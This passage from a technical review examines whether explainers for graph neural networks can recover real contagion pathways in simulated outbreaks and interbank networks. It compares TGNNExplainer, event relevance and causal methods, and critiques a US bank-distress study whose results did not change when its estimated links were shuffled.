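Xiong and colleagues tested these models with TGNNExplainer, an existing explainer for temporal GNNs. Despite its name, it works more like SubgraphX than GNNExplainer, because it uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of learning an edge mask.

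1. Start with a set of recent contacts near the predicted person, 25 by default and no more than two steps away.
2. Remove one contact at a time and run the model on those that remain.
3. Use the results, and a small neural network that estimates how important each contact is, to decide which removals to try next.
4. Stop at the chosen number of contacts and return the set that best preserves the prediction.

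TGNNExplainer's weakness is that it removes contacts from the embedding stage but leaves the nodes' memories unchanged. Suppose K is sick and meets L on day 1, L meets M on day 5, and M meets N on day 9. By day 9, N's memory can carry a trace of K's infection. Removing the meeting between K and L from the embedding stage doesn't erase that trace, so the prediction hardly changes and the meeting looks unimportant, even though N would not have been at risk without it.

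#### How many chains the methods found

Xiong and colleagues propose event relevance, a method that extends walk scores to the whole model, including updates to the memory it stores for each person. A contact's score is the share of the prediction that passes through its messages, plus any share that its features contribute directly in the embedding stage.

A method's ranking of the contacts scores 1 if the top $k$ include at least one complete correct chain, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the methods by their average score over different values of $k$. Even a perfect ranking averages below 1, since a chain of three contacts cannot fit into the top two.

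| Method | Average chain recall |
|---|---|
| Event relevance | 0.844 |
| Event relevance, counting only the contact's own features | 0.563 |
| Removing contacts one at a time | 0.352 |
| Gradient × input | 0.125 |
| Event relevance, embedding stage only | 0.104 |
| TGNNExplainer | 0.055 |
| TGNNExplainer, adapted to include memory | 0.021 |

Limiting event relevance to the embedding stage cut its score from 0.844 to 0.104. The method was otherwise the same, so the drop is good evidence that the model stored most of the information about the chains in its memory. In Xiong and colleagues' illustrated example, the methods that ignored memory found at most the last few contacts of the chain.

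The second row shows why we need to look beyond a contact's own features. Whether two people wore masks affects the chance of infection, but their meeting matters mainly because one of them had already caught the disease, and a message carries that information from earlier contacts. Counting everything that passes through the message raised the score from 0.563 to 0.844.

But memory does not fully explain TGNNExplainer's low score. When Xiong and colleagues adapted it to also change the memories when removing a contact, the score fell to 0.021. Starting the search from different sets of contacts didn't help either. TGNNExplainer may also score low because it looks for a small set of contacts that preserves the prediction. If a few contacts are enough for the model to predict infection, they need not form a complete chain.

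Xiong and colleagues did not test GNNExplainer, which has a similar objective, so its chain recall could be higher or lower. Their result still shows that a method designed to find small explanatory subgraphs can miss nearly all the transmission chains, even when the model predicts almost as well as possible.

The measure is also easy to satisfy, because a method needs to find only one correct chain. In the illustrated case, none of the methods found the less likely chains. Xiong and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the model can predict an infection well from one chain. But a contact tracer who misses a chain could miss a source who goes on infecting others.

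#### When there are several causes

Removing contacts one at a time did better than TGNNExplainer, but it works less well when evidence is redundant. Xiong and colleagues showed this in a second simulation, where a model detects groups of malicious users in a social network. A group counts as malicious if its six links form a house shape and all appear within seven time steps. The same shape is harmless if it takes longer to form, so the model has to use the timing as well as the links. The model was 99.0% accurate.

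With one malicious group in the network, removing links one at a time worked about as well as event relevance. With two or more, it often failed because the remaining groups still supported the prediction. An outbreak with several possible sources would cause the same problem. On a test set where half the networks had more than one group, average precision (the share of selected links that belonged to a malicious group) was 0.874 for event relevance, 0.714 for removing links one at a time, and 0.237 for TGNNExplainer.

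Removing events one at a time also takes too long on large datasets. Xiong and colleagues estimate that it would take about 325 days on a record of 468,558 political events, compared with 20 minutes for event relevance. The political data have no known chains, but two examples show a difference similar to the one in the simulated outbreak. TGNNExplainer selected only events from the previous one or two days, while event relevance also selected events from two to five months earlier.

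### Scoring contacts together

Even event relevance can miss part of a chain if it scores each contact separately. In one simulated outbreak, the correct chain to person 199 consisted of three contacts:

- person 1 and person 482 at time 5;
- person 482 and person 226 at time 39;
- person 226 and person 199 at time 77.

Two of these contacts had positive scores and the third had a negative one, so keeping only the positive-scoring contacts would have broken the chain.

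Xiong and colleagues then scored sets of three contacts by the share of the prediction that passed through all three. The correct chain ranked first with a score of 1.13, ahead of 0.73 for the next set. A score can exceed 1 because others are negative. In a second example, the correct chain had two contacts, and the one that directly involved the predicted person had a negative score. Scoring pairs of contacts again ranked the correct chain first.

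As with edges in static GNNs, a contact's score sums the contributions of all the paths that run through it, so it can be negative even if the path along the chain contributes strongly and positively. A joint score isolates the contribution that passes through the whole chain.

This is promising for finding transmission paths, but Xiong and colleagues show only two examples and give no overall success rate for joint scoring. The user also has to choose the number of contacts in advance, but the length of the chain is usually unknown in a real outbreak. The number of possible sets also grows quickly. A network of 1,000 contacts has about 166 million sets of three, although most could not form a chain.

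### What simulations provide that real data do not

One advantage these tests give explainers is a complete network. In real outbreaks and banking systems, some links are missing from the data. If each contact has a 10% chance of being absent from the records, a chain of three contacts is complete only 73% of the time. If the chance is 30%, this falls to 34%. An explainer that works only with recorded contacts cannot return a full chain when one of its contacts is missing, however faithful the explainer is to the model.

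Researchers who run a simulation also know the transmission rule, and they know that no hidden cause, such as a shared source of infection, makes two people ill at the same time. They can repeat an outbreak 1,000 times to find out which chains are likely, while a real outbreak happens once and may follow an unlikely route.

In the simulation by Xiong and colleagues, a chain of three contacts without masks has a probability of up to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If both people wear masks at two of the three contacts, the probability is at most 0.9%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the chain would not count as correct even if the infection spread along it. A good score therefore means that a method finds likely chains, but a contact tracer or bank supervisor usually wants to know what happened in a particular case.

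Finally, the models in these tests are unusually accurate, and the researchers can work out the highest possible accuracy. With real data, nobody knows that limit. A model that is right 82% of the time might have learned nearly everything there is to learn, or it might have missed the main way the disease spreads. If it missed that, even an explanation perfectly faithful to the model would leave out the real transmission path.

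## From a model's reliance on an edge to a cause in the world

Explainers test whether a GNN relies on an edge by changing the GNN's input. A supervisor who wants to stop contagion has to change the banking system, which can have very different effects.

### Two ways to remove an edge

Suppose a GNN predicts that bank 2 will fail, and an explainer highlights bank 2's loan to bank 1. Deleting the loan from the input and rerunning the same model shows how much the prediction depended on the record of the loan. But whether bank 2 would survive if it sold the loan, or had never made it, depends on why banks fail, and a model can predict failures well without having learned their causes.

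Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines contagion by what would happen if we could intervene in the world. For the two banks, the contagion effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y_2(\text{bank 1 fails}) - Y_2(\text{bank 1 survives})\right]$$

where $Y_2$ is 1 if bank 2 fails and 0 if it survives. The first term is bank 2's probability of failure if we made bank 1 fail, and the second is its probability if we kept bank 1 afloat. The explainers described so far measure changes in a model's output, so none of them estimates this difference.

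### A shock that looks like contagion

Two banks in the same region have a loan between them. In any year, a regional shock occurs with probability 0.2. Each bank fails with probability 0.5 if the shock occurs and 0.02 if it does not. In either case, the banks fail independently of each other, so the loan does not transmit failure.

Each bank's overall probability of failure is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 11.6%. The probability that both fail is 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.02², or 5.03%. If bank 1 has failed, bank 2's probability of failure is 5.03/11.6, or 43%. If bank 1 has survived, it is 7%. Bank 1's failure is a warning because, given that failure, the probability that the shock has occurred is 86%.

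A GNN whose input omits the shock predicts better if it uses the loan. If it had also been trained on unconnected banks, deleting the loan from its input would lower its predicted probability that bank 2 fails from 43% to 11.6%, and a faithful explainer would rank the loan as important. But if someone forced bank 1 to fail in a randomly chosen year, bank 2 would still fail with its ordinary probability of 11.6%, and rescuing bank 1 would not help bank 2.

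Now suppose there is no regional shock and the loan does transmit losses. Bank 1 fails with a probability of 11.6%, and its failure raises bank 2's probability of failing from 7% to 43%.

| Probability that bank 2 fails | Shared shock | Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| When we observe that bank 1 has failed | 43% | 43% |
| When we observe that bank 1 has survived | 7% | 7% |
| If we force bank 1 to fail | 11.6% | 43% |
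| If we keep bank 1 afloat | 11.6% | 7% |

A dataset that records only the loan and the failures would look the same in both cases, so a GNN would learn the same predictions and an explainer would return the same explanation. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better explainer would distinguish the two cases.

### What hides contagion in observed networks

#### Similar nodes connect

People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or they may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may have been collapsing. Holding Joey back would tend to stop Ian from jumping only if Joey influenced him.

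Shalizi and Thomas show that if an unrecorded trait affects both who is connected and what happens to them, we cannot separate its effect from contagion using observational data without strong further assumptions. For example, suppose half of all banks specialize in property loans, and banks lend only to banks of their own type. We can then infer a bank's type from that of a bank it lends to, but not from that of a bank picked at random. If a property slump brings down one bank, its counterparties are also likely to fail, however small the loans between them.

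GNNs pass messages only along recorded edges, so they compare banks that are already similar. A faithful explanation would highlight the loan between two failed property lenders, but it could not include their property lending if the data did not record it.

Researchers can solve the problem by recording every trait that affects the outcome, or every trait that affects who connects with whom, but either is hard to do. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread. The study matched users on 46 characteristics, but an unrecorded trait could still have affected both their friendships and their decision to join.

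Another option is to look at pairs of banks where one cannot influence the other. If a bank's failure predicts failures at banks that are just as similar to it but have no direct or indirect exposure to it, at least part of the pattern comes from something other than contagion.

Shalizi and Thomas also propose a test that ignores the network:

1. Divide the nodes into two groups at random.
2. Predict the first group's outcomes from the second group's earlier outcomes, controlling for the first group's own past.
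3. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.

Under the paper's assumptions, the second group's past helps prediction only if there is contagion. The paper warns that the test may rarely detect contagion even when it exists. The causal model also omits shared shocks, so the test doesn't rule them out.

An explanation that highlights a bank's own features also doesn't show that its connections were harmless. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people start with random choices and then repeatedly copy their neighbours, who tend to share a fixed trait with them. The trait doesn't affect anyone's choice, but it soon predicts the choices because copying makes each cluster more alike. An explainer could correctly identify the trait as something a GNN relied on, even though the choices spread by contagion.

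#### Shared shocks

Ogburn gives the example of two students, Cam and Sam, who move to the same neighbourhood, where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Both gain weight, whether or not either influences the other. This is the same problem as the regional shock, and a faithful explanation would show the tie between Cam and Sam.

The most direct remedy is to record the shock. In the two-bank example, a model given this information would predict a failure probability for bank 2 of 50% with the shock or 2% without it, regardless of bank 1, and would no longer rely on the loan. If the shock is hard to measure, an analyst can compare unconnected banks in the same region. They would show the same 43% and 7%, so the analyst could tell that the loan was not responsible. Ogburn thinks that giving each community its own baseline in the analysis could be a good solution, but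 only if researchers know which communities matter and who belongs to them.

Shared shocks also reduce the amount of evidence in a dataset. Ogburn gives the effective sample size for estimating an average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + b_n/\sigma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each one, and $b_n$ is the sum of the covariances between different observations, divided by $n$. The failures of the two banks in the example have a correlation of 0.36. If all 199 banking groups in the euro area network were correlated this strongly, one year of data would tell us as much about the average failure rate as fewer than three independent banks. Data from several separate crises would be much more informative than data on many banks in one crisis.

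#### Mutual influence

When the members of a group all affect one another, it is hard to separate their influence from what they have in common. Economists call this the reflection problem. Shalizi and Thomas describe a 1993 result by the economist Charles Manski that we generally cannot tell from data on individuals and group averages how much the group influences each member, unless we make strong assumptions about the form of that influence.

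A simple model shows why. Suppose bank $i$'s distress $d_i$ depends on its own losses $x_i$, the group's average distress $\bar{d}$ and the group's average losses $\bar{x}$:

$$d_i = a + \beta \bar{d} + x_i + \delta \bar{x}$$

Here $\beta$ measures contagion. The term $\delta \bar{x}$ could represent a weak property market that hurts every bank and also shows up in their average losses. If $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, averaging over the group gives $\bar{d} = 2a + 2\bar{x}$, so $d_i = 2a + x_i + \bar{x}$. If instead $\beta = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, we get the same formula once we adjust the constant to match. The two cases therefore fit the data equally well, even though half of the group's average distress passes to each bank in the first case and none does in the second.

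A GNN that averages the losses of connected banks could represent either contagion or a shared cause of distress, and an explainer would highlight the same edges in both cases. An event that harms one bank for reasons unrelated to the others, such as a large internal fraud, would help distinguish the two. If the other banks' distress then rises, this is evidence of contagion.

Ogburn points out that when a person has several friends, one friend's effect on that person isn't well defined unless we also specify what the other friends do. In the earlier example of four banks, the failure of bank 1 brings down bank 4 only if bank 2 also fails, and a single score for the edge from bank 1 to bank 4 cannot represent this condition.

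#### Missing and misdirected edges

In the outbreak described by Duault and colleagues, an unrecorded person, U, infects both A and C. If A and C also met, a model without data on U may learn to predict C's illness from A's. A faithful explanation would then show the contact between A and C, which transmitted nothing, because U's contacts with them are missing from the data. The same can happen with banks, since some recorded exposures are only estimates.

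Recording an edge in the wrong direction causes a different problem. A loan moves money from the lender to the borrower, but if the borrower fails, the loss goes to the lender. If the edge points the way the money moved, a GNN that follows edge direction cannot use that edge to pass the borrower's distress to the lender. Making the edge undirected would let the distress through, but the edge would no longer show who could harm whom. *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2025) argues that leaving out direction also makes explanations worse.

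The main solution is better records, such as exposures reported by both the lender and the borrower. Comparing the two reports can reveal missing links and links recorded in the wrong direction.

Even correct edge directions do not prove contagion. Some researchers have argued that if a person's outcome follows the outcome of a friend they named more closely than the friend's follows theirs, the friend must have influenced them. Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument by simulating 400 people who did not influence each other. Friends tended to share a hidden trait, and people preferred to name friends whose trait was close to average. The named friend's estimated effect on the person who named them was still larger than the reverse in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

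#### Unknown timing

If the data show only which banks failed during a year, even a correct set of links could fit several orders of failure. Exact dates help by ruling out that a later failure caused an earlier one, but they cannot show that the earlier failure caused the later one. In Ogburn's example, Cam gains weight months before Sam because Sam keeps taking the bus to a distant grocery store. Similarly, a shock might bring down a weak bank in March and a stronger one in June without any loss passing between them.

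Researchers sometimes try to remove existing similarities by controlling for both people's earlier outcomes. Ogburn gives an example of how this can fail, in which Pat and Lee become friends because injuries have stopped them from running. They may start at the same weight, but Pat gains weight before Lee does. Their earlier weights don't capture the injuries that will affect both later. Similarly, two banks can have the same capital today and hold the same bad loans, which one bank writes off first. Supervisors would need data on the loans as well as on past capital.

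### Explainers described as causal

Several papers describe their explainers as causal. In most of them, the effect in question is an effect on the GNN's output.

#### Gem and Granger causality

*Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) introduces Gem, a method based on Granger causality. One variable Granger-causes another if we can predict the second better with the first than without it.

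1. Run the trained GNN on the computation graph $G^c$ and calculate its loss $\delta$ against the true label.
2. Delete one edge $e_j$, run the GNN again, and record the increase in the loss: $\Delta_{\delta, e_j} = \delta_{G^c \setminus \{e_j\}} - \delta_{G^c}$.
3. Do this for every edge and keep those with the largest increases, subject to rules such as requiring a connected subgraph.
4. Train a second network to produce similar subgraphs for new predictions.

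If both banks in the shared-shock example fail, deleting the loan raises the model's loss from 0.84 to 2.15. Gem would classify the loan as a cause, which is correct only as a statement about the model's predictions.

Because Gem uses the true label, the score can also change when the model's behaviour does not. If bank 1 fails but bank 2 survives, deleting the loan lowers the model's loss from 0.57 to 0.12, so the loan's contribution becomes negative. The model's input and prediction are the same whether bank 2 fails or survives.

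Lin and colleagues acknowledge that edges are interdependent, so testing them one at a time can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, a neighbour one step away may also be reachable in two steps. They use the rules in step 3 to reduce this problem, but the right rules depend on the task. Connected subgraphs make sense for chemical groups, but not for every kind of graph.

Nguyen, Boersma and Acar (2025), in *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, use the same calculation to explain fraud predictions on a network of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and 822,942 wallets. They give the original definition of Granger causality for data over time, in which past values of $X$ must improve predictions of $Y$ beyond what past values of $Y$ provide:

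$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t, \ldots, X_t, \ldots) < \mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t, \ldots)$$

The explainer only compares the GNN's loss with and without an edge. Although the data cover 49 time steps, this comparison doesn't test whether one node's past helps predict another's future.

Even Granger's original test would not rule out a shared shock. If each shock brings down the weaker bank first, that bank's failure helps predict the stronger bank's failure and therefore Granger-causes it.

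#### OrphicX

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *OrphicX*, try to separate causal from spurious features in a compressed representation of the graph. They train the causal part, $Z_c$, to have a large effect on the GNN's prediction $y$, then turn it into an edge mask. Their assumed causal graph treats the node attributes $X$ as a confounder, which here means that they affect both the graph's structure and the prediction. To correct for this, they use the backdoor adjustment formula:

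$$P(y \mid do(Z_c)) = \sum_X P(y \mid Z_c, X)\,P(X)$$

The expression $do(Z_c)$ means setting $Z_c$ to a value instead of observing it. The formula weights each $X$ by how common it is overall, whereas ordinary conditioning would weight it by how common it is alongside that value of $Z_c$.

The same formula would solve the two-bank problem if the data recorded the shock. We would replace $Z_c$ with the failure of bank 1, $X$ with the shock, and $y$ with the actual failure of bank 2. Using the overall probabilities of shock and no shock as weights gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 11.6%, which is the correct probability that bank 2 fails when bank 1 is forced to fail. Conditioning on bank 1's failure would raise the shock's weight to 86% and give the misleading 43%.

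In OrphicX, however, $y$ is the GNN's prediction, and the method does not use true labels. Its causal claim is about the model and depends on the assumed causal graph and on whether training separates the two kinds of features.

#### Neural causal models

Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, argue that methods like Gem and OrphicX use causal ideas without providing truly causal explanations. Their method, CXGNN, builds a causal model around each node, assuming that the node's outcome depends on its neighbours and on unobserved node and edge effects. It trains neural networks to represent these relationships, then scores each node by estimating what would happen after an intervention on a neighbour. The explanation is the neighbourhood of the highest-scoring node.

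Behnam and Wang acknowledge that causal relationships cannot be recovered from the joint distribution of graphs and labels alone. CXGNN instead takes its causal structure from the input graph. In a study of contagion, this assumes much of what the study is supposed to find out. If the recorded network includes a loan that transmits nothing and omits the regional shock, the method has no independent evidence for correcting either error.

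The tests give little reason to extend CXGNN's claim to real contagion. On artificial graphs, it returned exactly the planted pattern between 44% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 2.2% for GNNExplainer. But its training procedure takes node labels as input, and in these tests the labels mark which nodes belong to the planted pattern. The reported match rates of 67% and 75% on two sets of real molecules use a looser standard, which counts part of the correct answer as a match if it is at least 60% of the full size.

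#### Stability under changing conditions

Zhang and colleagues designed their generalization test to identify causes in the world. They assume that each graph consists of a causal part and a separate spurious part, and that the causal part relates to the label in the same way in all conditions.

In the shared-shock example, an explanation that contains the loan could pass a test of generalization even though the loan transmits nothing. If the shock's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, bank 2's probability of failure is 48% when bank 1 has failed and 18% when it has not. These numbers differ from those before the rise, but the loan still helps predict whether bank 2 fails.

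### Inferring transmission directly

Other methods estimate transmission directly. They need assumptions about how contagion works, but those assumptions are explicit, and researchers do not have to infer a route from a model trained to predict something else.

#### Networks from repeated outbreaks

*Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) introduced NetInf, a method that reconstructs a hidden network from the times at which nodes became infected. It uses many cascades, each of which is one outbreak or one piece of news spreading through the same network. If one node is repeatedly infected soon after another, there is probably an edge between them.

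For example, suppose U falls ill on day 1, V on day 2 and W on day 3. In one version of the model, the probability that one person infected another is proportional to $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$, where $\Delta$ is the delay between their illnesses. With $\alpha$ = 1 day, V is 2.7 times as likely as U to have infected W. A single outbreak gives only weak evidence, but other outbreaks can settle the question, for instance if W often falls ill soon after V when U is healthy.

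NetInf finds the most likely transmission tree for each cascade, then adds the edge that most improves the fit across all cascades. It repeats this until the network has a chosen number of edges. It also allows for infections from outside the network by giving every unconnected pair a small probability of transmission.

In simulations with 1,024 nodes, NetInf's accuracy depended heavily on how many edges had transmitted at least once. When NetInf returned as many edges as the true network had, 92–98% of them were correct if 99% of the true edges had transmitted, but 31–39% were correct if only half had. NetInf cannot find an edge that never transmitted, because the data contain no evidence of it.

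Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues found that NetInf needs about two transmissions per edge to recover most of a network, and more when outbreaks are large. At that rate, the euro area network with 1,264 exposures would require about 2,500 observed transmissions. Bank failures are far too rare to provide that many, and the network would change while they accumulated, but NetInf assumes a fixed network. *Submodular Inference of Diffusion Networks from Multiple Trees* (2012) proposes a successor that considers more than the single most likely tree and is designed for cases with few cascades.

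NetInf also assumes that each node has only one infector. This is reasonable for many diseases, but it does not fit a bank that fails from two combined losses. The method does not rule out every common cause either. If regional shocks repeatedly bring down the same weak bank just before the same stronger one, the pattern looks like an edge from the weak bank to the stronger one.

#### Predicting who infected whom

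Hurtado and Marculescu (2025), in *Graph Learning for Bidirectional Disease Contact Tracing on Real Human Mobility Data*, train a model to classify each contact as a transmission or not. They use 2020 phone location data from Austin, Texas, and count two people as in contact if they visited the same place within the same hour. For each newly infected person, they collect all of that day's contacts. They score a possible source higher if it lies on paths to several infected people, and the model uses these scores to classify the contacts.

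The model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted transmissions that are correct with the share of true transmissions it finds, was 94%. Unlike an explainer's fidelity score, this directly measures how well the model identifies transmissions. The movements are real, but Hurtado and Marculescu had no health data for the people involved, so the correct answers came from simulated infections.

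The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in practice. It recorded the exact day of each infection, which contact tracers often don't know, and gave each person a single infector.

### Finding the source from one snapshot

Sometimes investigators know only who is infected at one moment and want to find where the outbreak began. Sterchi, Brack and Hilfiker (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Source Detection*, review and test GNNs designed for this task. They simulate 500 outbreaks from every node of a known network and train a GNN to identify the source from a snapshot of who is susceptible, infected or recovered. The GNN gives each node a probability of being the source, so they use no separate explainer.

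The table shows how often the true source was among each method's five highest-ranked nodes. Betweenness ranks infected nodes by how many of the shortest paths between other infected nodes run through them. The last column shows the average number of nodes needed to account for 90% of the GNN's probability.

| Network | Nodes | Best GNN | Betweenness | Random infected nodes | Nodes for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
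| Karate club | 34 | 73% | 55% | 39% | 9 |
| Iceland | 75 | 58% | 37% | 27% | 19 |
| Dolphins | 62 | 60% | 43% | 33% | 15 |
| Fraternity | 58 | 57% | 52% | 42% | 16 |
| Workplace | 92 | 56% | 46% | 38% | 23 |
| High school | 327 | 48% | 46% | 38% | 96 |

The GNN was best on every network, but on the high school network it barely beat betweenness and needed 96 people to cover 90% of the probability. Random guesses do surprisingly well because some outbreaks infect so few people that five guesses include most or all of those infected.

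Part of this difficulty comes from the snapshot itself. In one outbreak on the Iceland network, three nodes had equivalent positions and the same infection status, so the GNN correctly gave them equal probabilities. Even a better model would need further evidence, such as infection dates, to tell them apart.

Accuracy also fell as outbreaks grew older, although the GNN continued to do better than chance. This agrees with a theoretical result by Shah and Zaman, who introduced the problem in 2010. They showed that in a simple epidemic on certain networks without loops, the probability of finding the source approaches a positive limit over time, though that limit can be too low to identify one person with confidence.

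The main tests assume that investigators know how long the disease has been spreading and how infectious it is. When Sterchi and colleagues trained the GNN on a wide range of possible durations, its accuracy fell on every network, though only slightly on some. Uncertainty about the infection rate usually reduced accuracy modestly.

Sterchi and colleagues argue, contrary to some earlier papers, that GNN source detectors depend on a model of how a disease spreads, because the simulated training outbreaks always contain one. In their own tests, every outbreak starts at a single node and spreads only along recorded edges. If a regional shock had brought down several banks at once, a GNN trained this way would still divide all its probability among individual banks, as if one of them had started the crisis.

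## Evidence from bank and financial networks

In the literature review of a 2026 study of US banks, Uddin claims that GNNExplainer can reveal contagion pathways. But when Uddin ran it on a banking network, it returned an empty edge mask for every bank in the test data, so there was no subgraph to interpret. Uddin attributes this to an incompatibility between PyTorch Geometric and the code around the model. The study's other results suggest that a working explainer might not have found a pathway either.

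### Predicting distress at US banks

The study uses regulatory filings from 8,103 institutions over 58 quarters, from the start of 2010 to mid-2024. Each quarter's graph contains only the 200 largest banks, each with 13 features such as capital, profits and bad loans. Uddin's model, ST-GAT, passes messages through two graph layers, combines the results over eight quarters, and gives each bank a distress score between 0 and 1.

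A bank counts as distressed in a given quarter if at least one of these conditions holds:

- it appeared on the federal list of failed banks within the past four quarters;
- its Tier 1 capital ratio was below 6%;
- more than 5% of its loans were non-performing;
- its return on assets was below −1%.

The test data run from the start of 2023 to mid-2024 and contain 1,200 observations, one per bank per quarter. Only 43 are cases of distress, and six of those come from a single bank. The table shows several models' average precision, which measures how well they rank distressed banks above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.04.

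| Model | Links between banks | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None | 0.9439 |
| ST-GAT | Estimated | 0.9389 |
| ST-GAT | Shuffled | 0.9389 |
| GraphSAGE | Estimated | 0.9310 |
| ST-GAT without its memory of past quarters | Estimated | 0.9185 |
| LSTM | None | 0.9011 |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and uses no graph, did about as well as ST-GAT. Its lead of 0.005 is smaller than the variation between ST-GAT's training runs.

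Uddin tested how much each feature mattered by shuffling its values among the banks and measuring how much worse the model became at ranking the banks. Shuffling lowered the ROC AUC by 0.309 for return on assets and by 0.252 for the share of bad loans. None of the other 11 features lowered it when shuffled.

Those two features also help define distress. A return on assets below −1% is enough to label a bank as distressed, and the model receives the return on assets as an input. In the study's main example, the score for the first quarter of 2023 uses data up to and including that quarter, and Uddin compares it with the label for the same quarter. The model can therefore infer most of the label from a bank's own accounts. Uddin treats the overlap as a form of internal validation. It does show that the model learned the definition of distress, but training on this task does little to make a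 model learn how distress spreads.

### The edge-shuffling test

Shuffling the links reassigns them to random pairs of banks without changing their number. If ST-GAT's accuracy depended on which banks had lent to each other, it should have fallen, but average precision was 0.9389 with both the original and the shuffled links. This comparison is better evidence of whether the links matter than ST-GAT's lead of 0.038 over the LSTM, because those two models differ in much more than whether they use a graph.

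Uddin's explanation is that the estimated links were almost uniform. A bank with similar small exposures to many others receives much the same combined message whichever banks it is connected to. If so, the problem is the estimated network, and real exposures could still improve the predictions.

Shuffling near-uniform links should still make a small difference. Uddin discarded the smallest exposures and kept 8–12% of possible links, so the average bank has about 16–24 incoming links. Shuffling would replace most of these neighbours and slightly change the messages. Yet all three accuracy measures reported for this test, and their variation over five training runs, matched the original results to four decimal places.

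The results would also be identical if the links never affected the model's output, for example because of a coding error. Another of Uddin's tests supports this possibility. ST-GAT multiplies the weight of every link by a number that depends on economic conditions and that settled at around 0.5. Removing this multiplier should have roughly doubled the weights, but every reported figure again stayed the same.

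The empty edge masks fit this explanation too. If no edge affects the prediction, GNNExplainer's size penalty pushes all the mask weights down. This doesn't rule out the software problem that Uddin describes. A simple test would be to delete all the edges and check whether any bank's score changes.

No explainer can extract a pathway from a model whose predictions don't depend on the links, so it makes sense to test for this first by shuffling them. Rerunning the trained model on shuffled links shows whether it uses them, while training a new model on shuffled links shows whether the real ones contain useful information. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that GNNs sometimes rely on a graph that doesn't help, so a model can pass the first test and fail the second.

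### Estimating who lent to whom

Uddin had to estimate the links because US regulators don't publish the loans between individual banks. Public filings give only each bank's total lending to and total borrowing from other banks. There are 39,800 possible loans among 200 banks, but these totals provide at most 399 independent constraints.

To illustrate the problem, suppose three banks, X, Y and Z, each lend a total of 10 to the others and borrow a total of 10 from them. All three columns in this table fit those totals.

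| Loan | Circle | Even split | Reverse circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| X to Z | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Y to X | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Y to Z | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Z to X | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Z to Y | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose that each bank has capital of 6, that Y fails, and that its lenders recover nothing. In the circle, X loses 10 and fails, which causes Z to fail. In the reverse circle, Z fails first and causes X to fail. With an even split, X and Z lose 5 each and both survive. The same balance-sheet totals are therefore compatible with two opposite contagion pathways and with no contagion.

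Maximum-entropy reconstruction, the method Uddin used, chooses the exposures $a_{ij}$ that maximize

$$-\sum_{ij} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

while matching the totals. This favours spreading loans as widely as possible. The even split scores −48.3 and either circle scores −69.1, so the method chooses the even split. In practice, a computer starts with a rough table, scales each row to match that bank's lending, scales each column to match that bank's borrowing, and repeats until both fit.

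The estimated loans contain no information specific to any pair of banks. Each is the product of one number for the lender and one for the borrower, both calculated from the totals. Discarding small exposures doesn't change this, because a bank's size and capital still determine which of its links are kept. If an explainer highlighted one of these loans, the loan would reflect the two banks' sizes and would not be evidence that one had lent to the other.

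Real interbank networks are sparse, and a few large exposures dominate them. Uddin cites a 2014 paper by Anand, Craig and von Peter as evidence that maximum-entropy networks are too dispersed by comparison. Spreading the loans hid the contagion in the example above, but it can also create contagion that would not otherwise occur. If X had capital of 12 and Z had 4, Y's failure would bring down no other bank in the circle, but it would bring down Z if the loans were split evenly.

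Uddin recommends replacing maximum entropy with CReMA or a fitness model, which uses banks' characteristics to estimate which of them are connected. Both should produce sparser networks with a more realistic structure, but these networks could still connect the wrong banks. Access to confidential data on actual exposures, which Uddin also suggests, would therefore be more useful for tracing a pathway.

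Another approach is to estimate many possible networks instead of one. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) describes a Bayesian method for estimating individual debts from totals, which its developers applied to stress tests of European banks. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2024), in *Computing Systemic Risk Measures with Graph Neural Networks*, treat debts as random so that they can use reconstruction methods that return many networks.

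In the three-bank example, suppose X's loan to Y is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 10. When each bank has capital of 6, Y's failure spreads through X first in 40% of the networks, through Z first in another 40%, and doesn't spread in the remaining 20%. An analyst could run an explainer on many such networks and report how often each link appears in the explanations, which would show how much an explanation depends on guesses about the data.

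### What the links mean in other studies

Other financial GNNs use a different kind of link instead of estimating loans from totals. Umeorah and Fadina connect banks with similar accounts. Gonon and colleagues simulate debts between banks. *Predicting systemic risk in financial systems using Deep Graph Learning* (Balmaseda del Campo, Coronado Vaca and Cadenas-Santiago, 2023) also tests GNNs on financial networks. *DeXposure-FM* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses holdings recorded on blockchains.

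| Study | What a link means | What the model predicts | Check against a known event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin | A loan estimated from totals | Distress at a bank | No pathway checked |
| Umeorah and Fadina | Similar accounts, liquidity that moves together, or a bank's home country | Change in a bank's credit risk | Averages for crisis periods, but no pathway |
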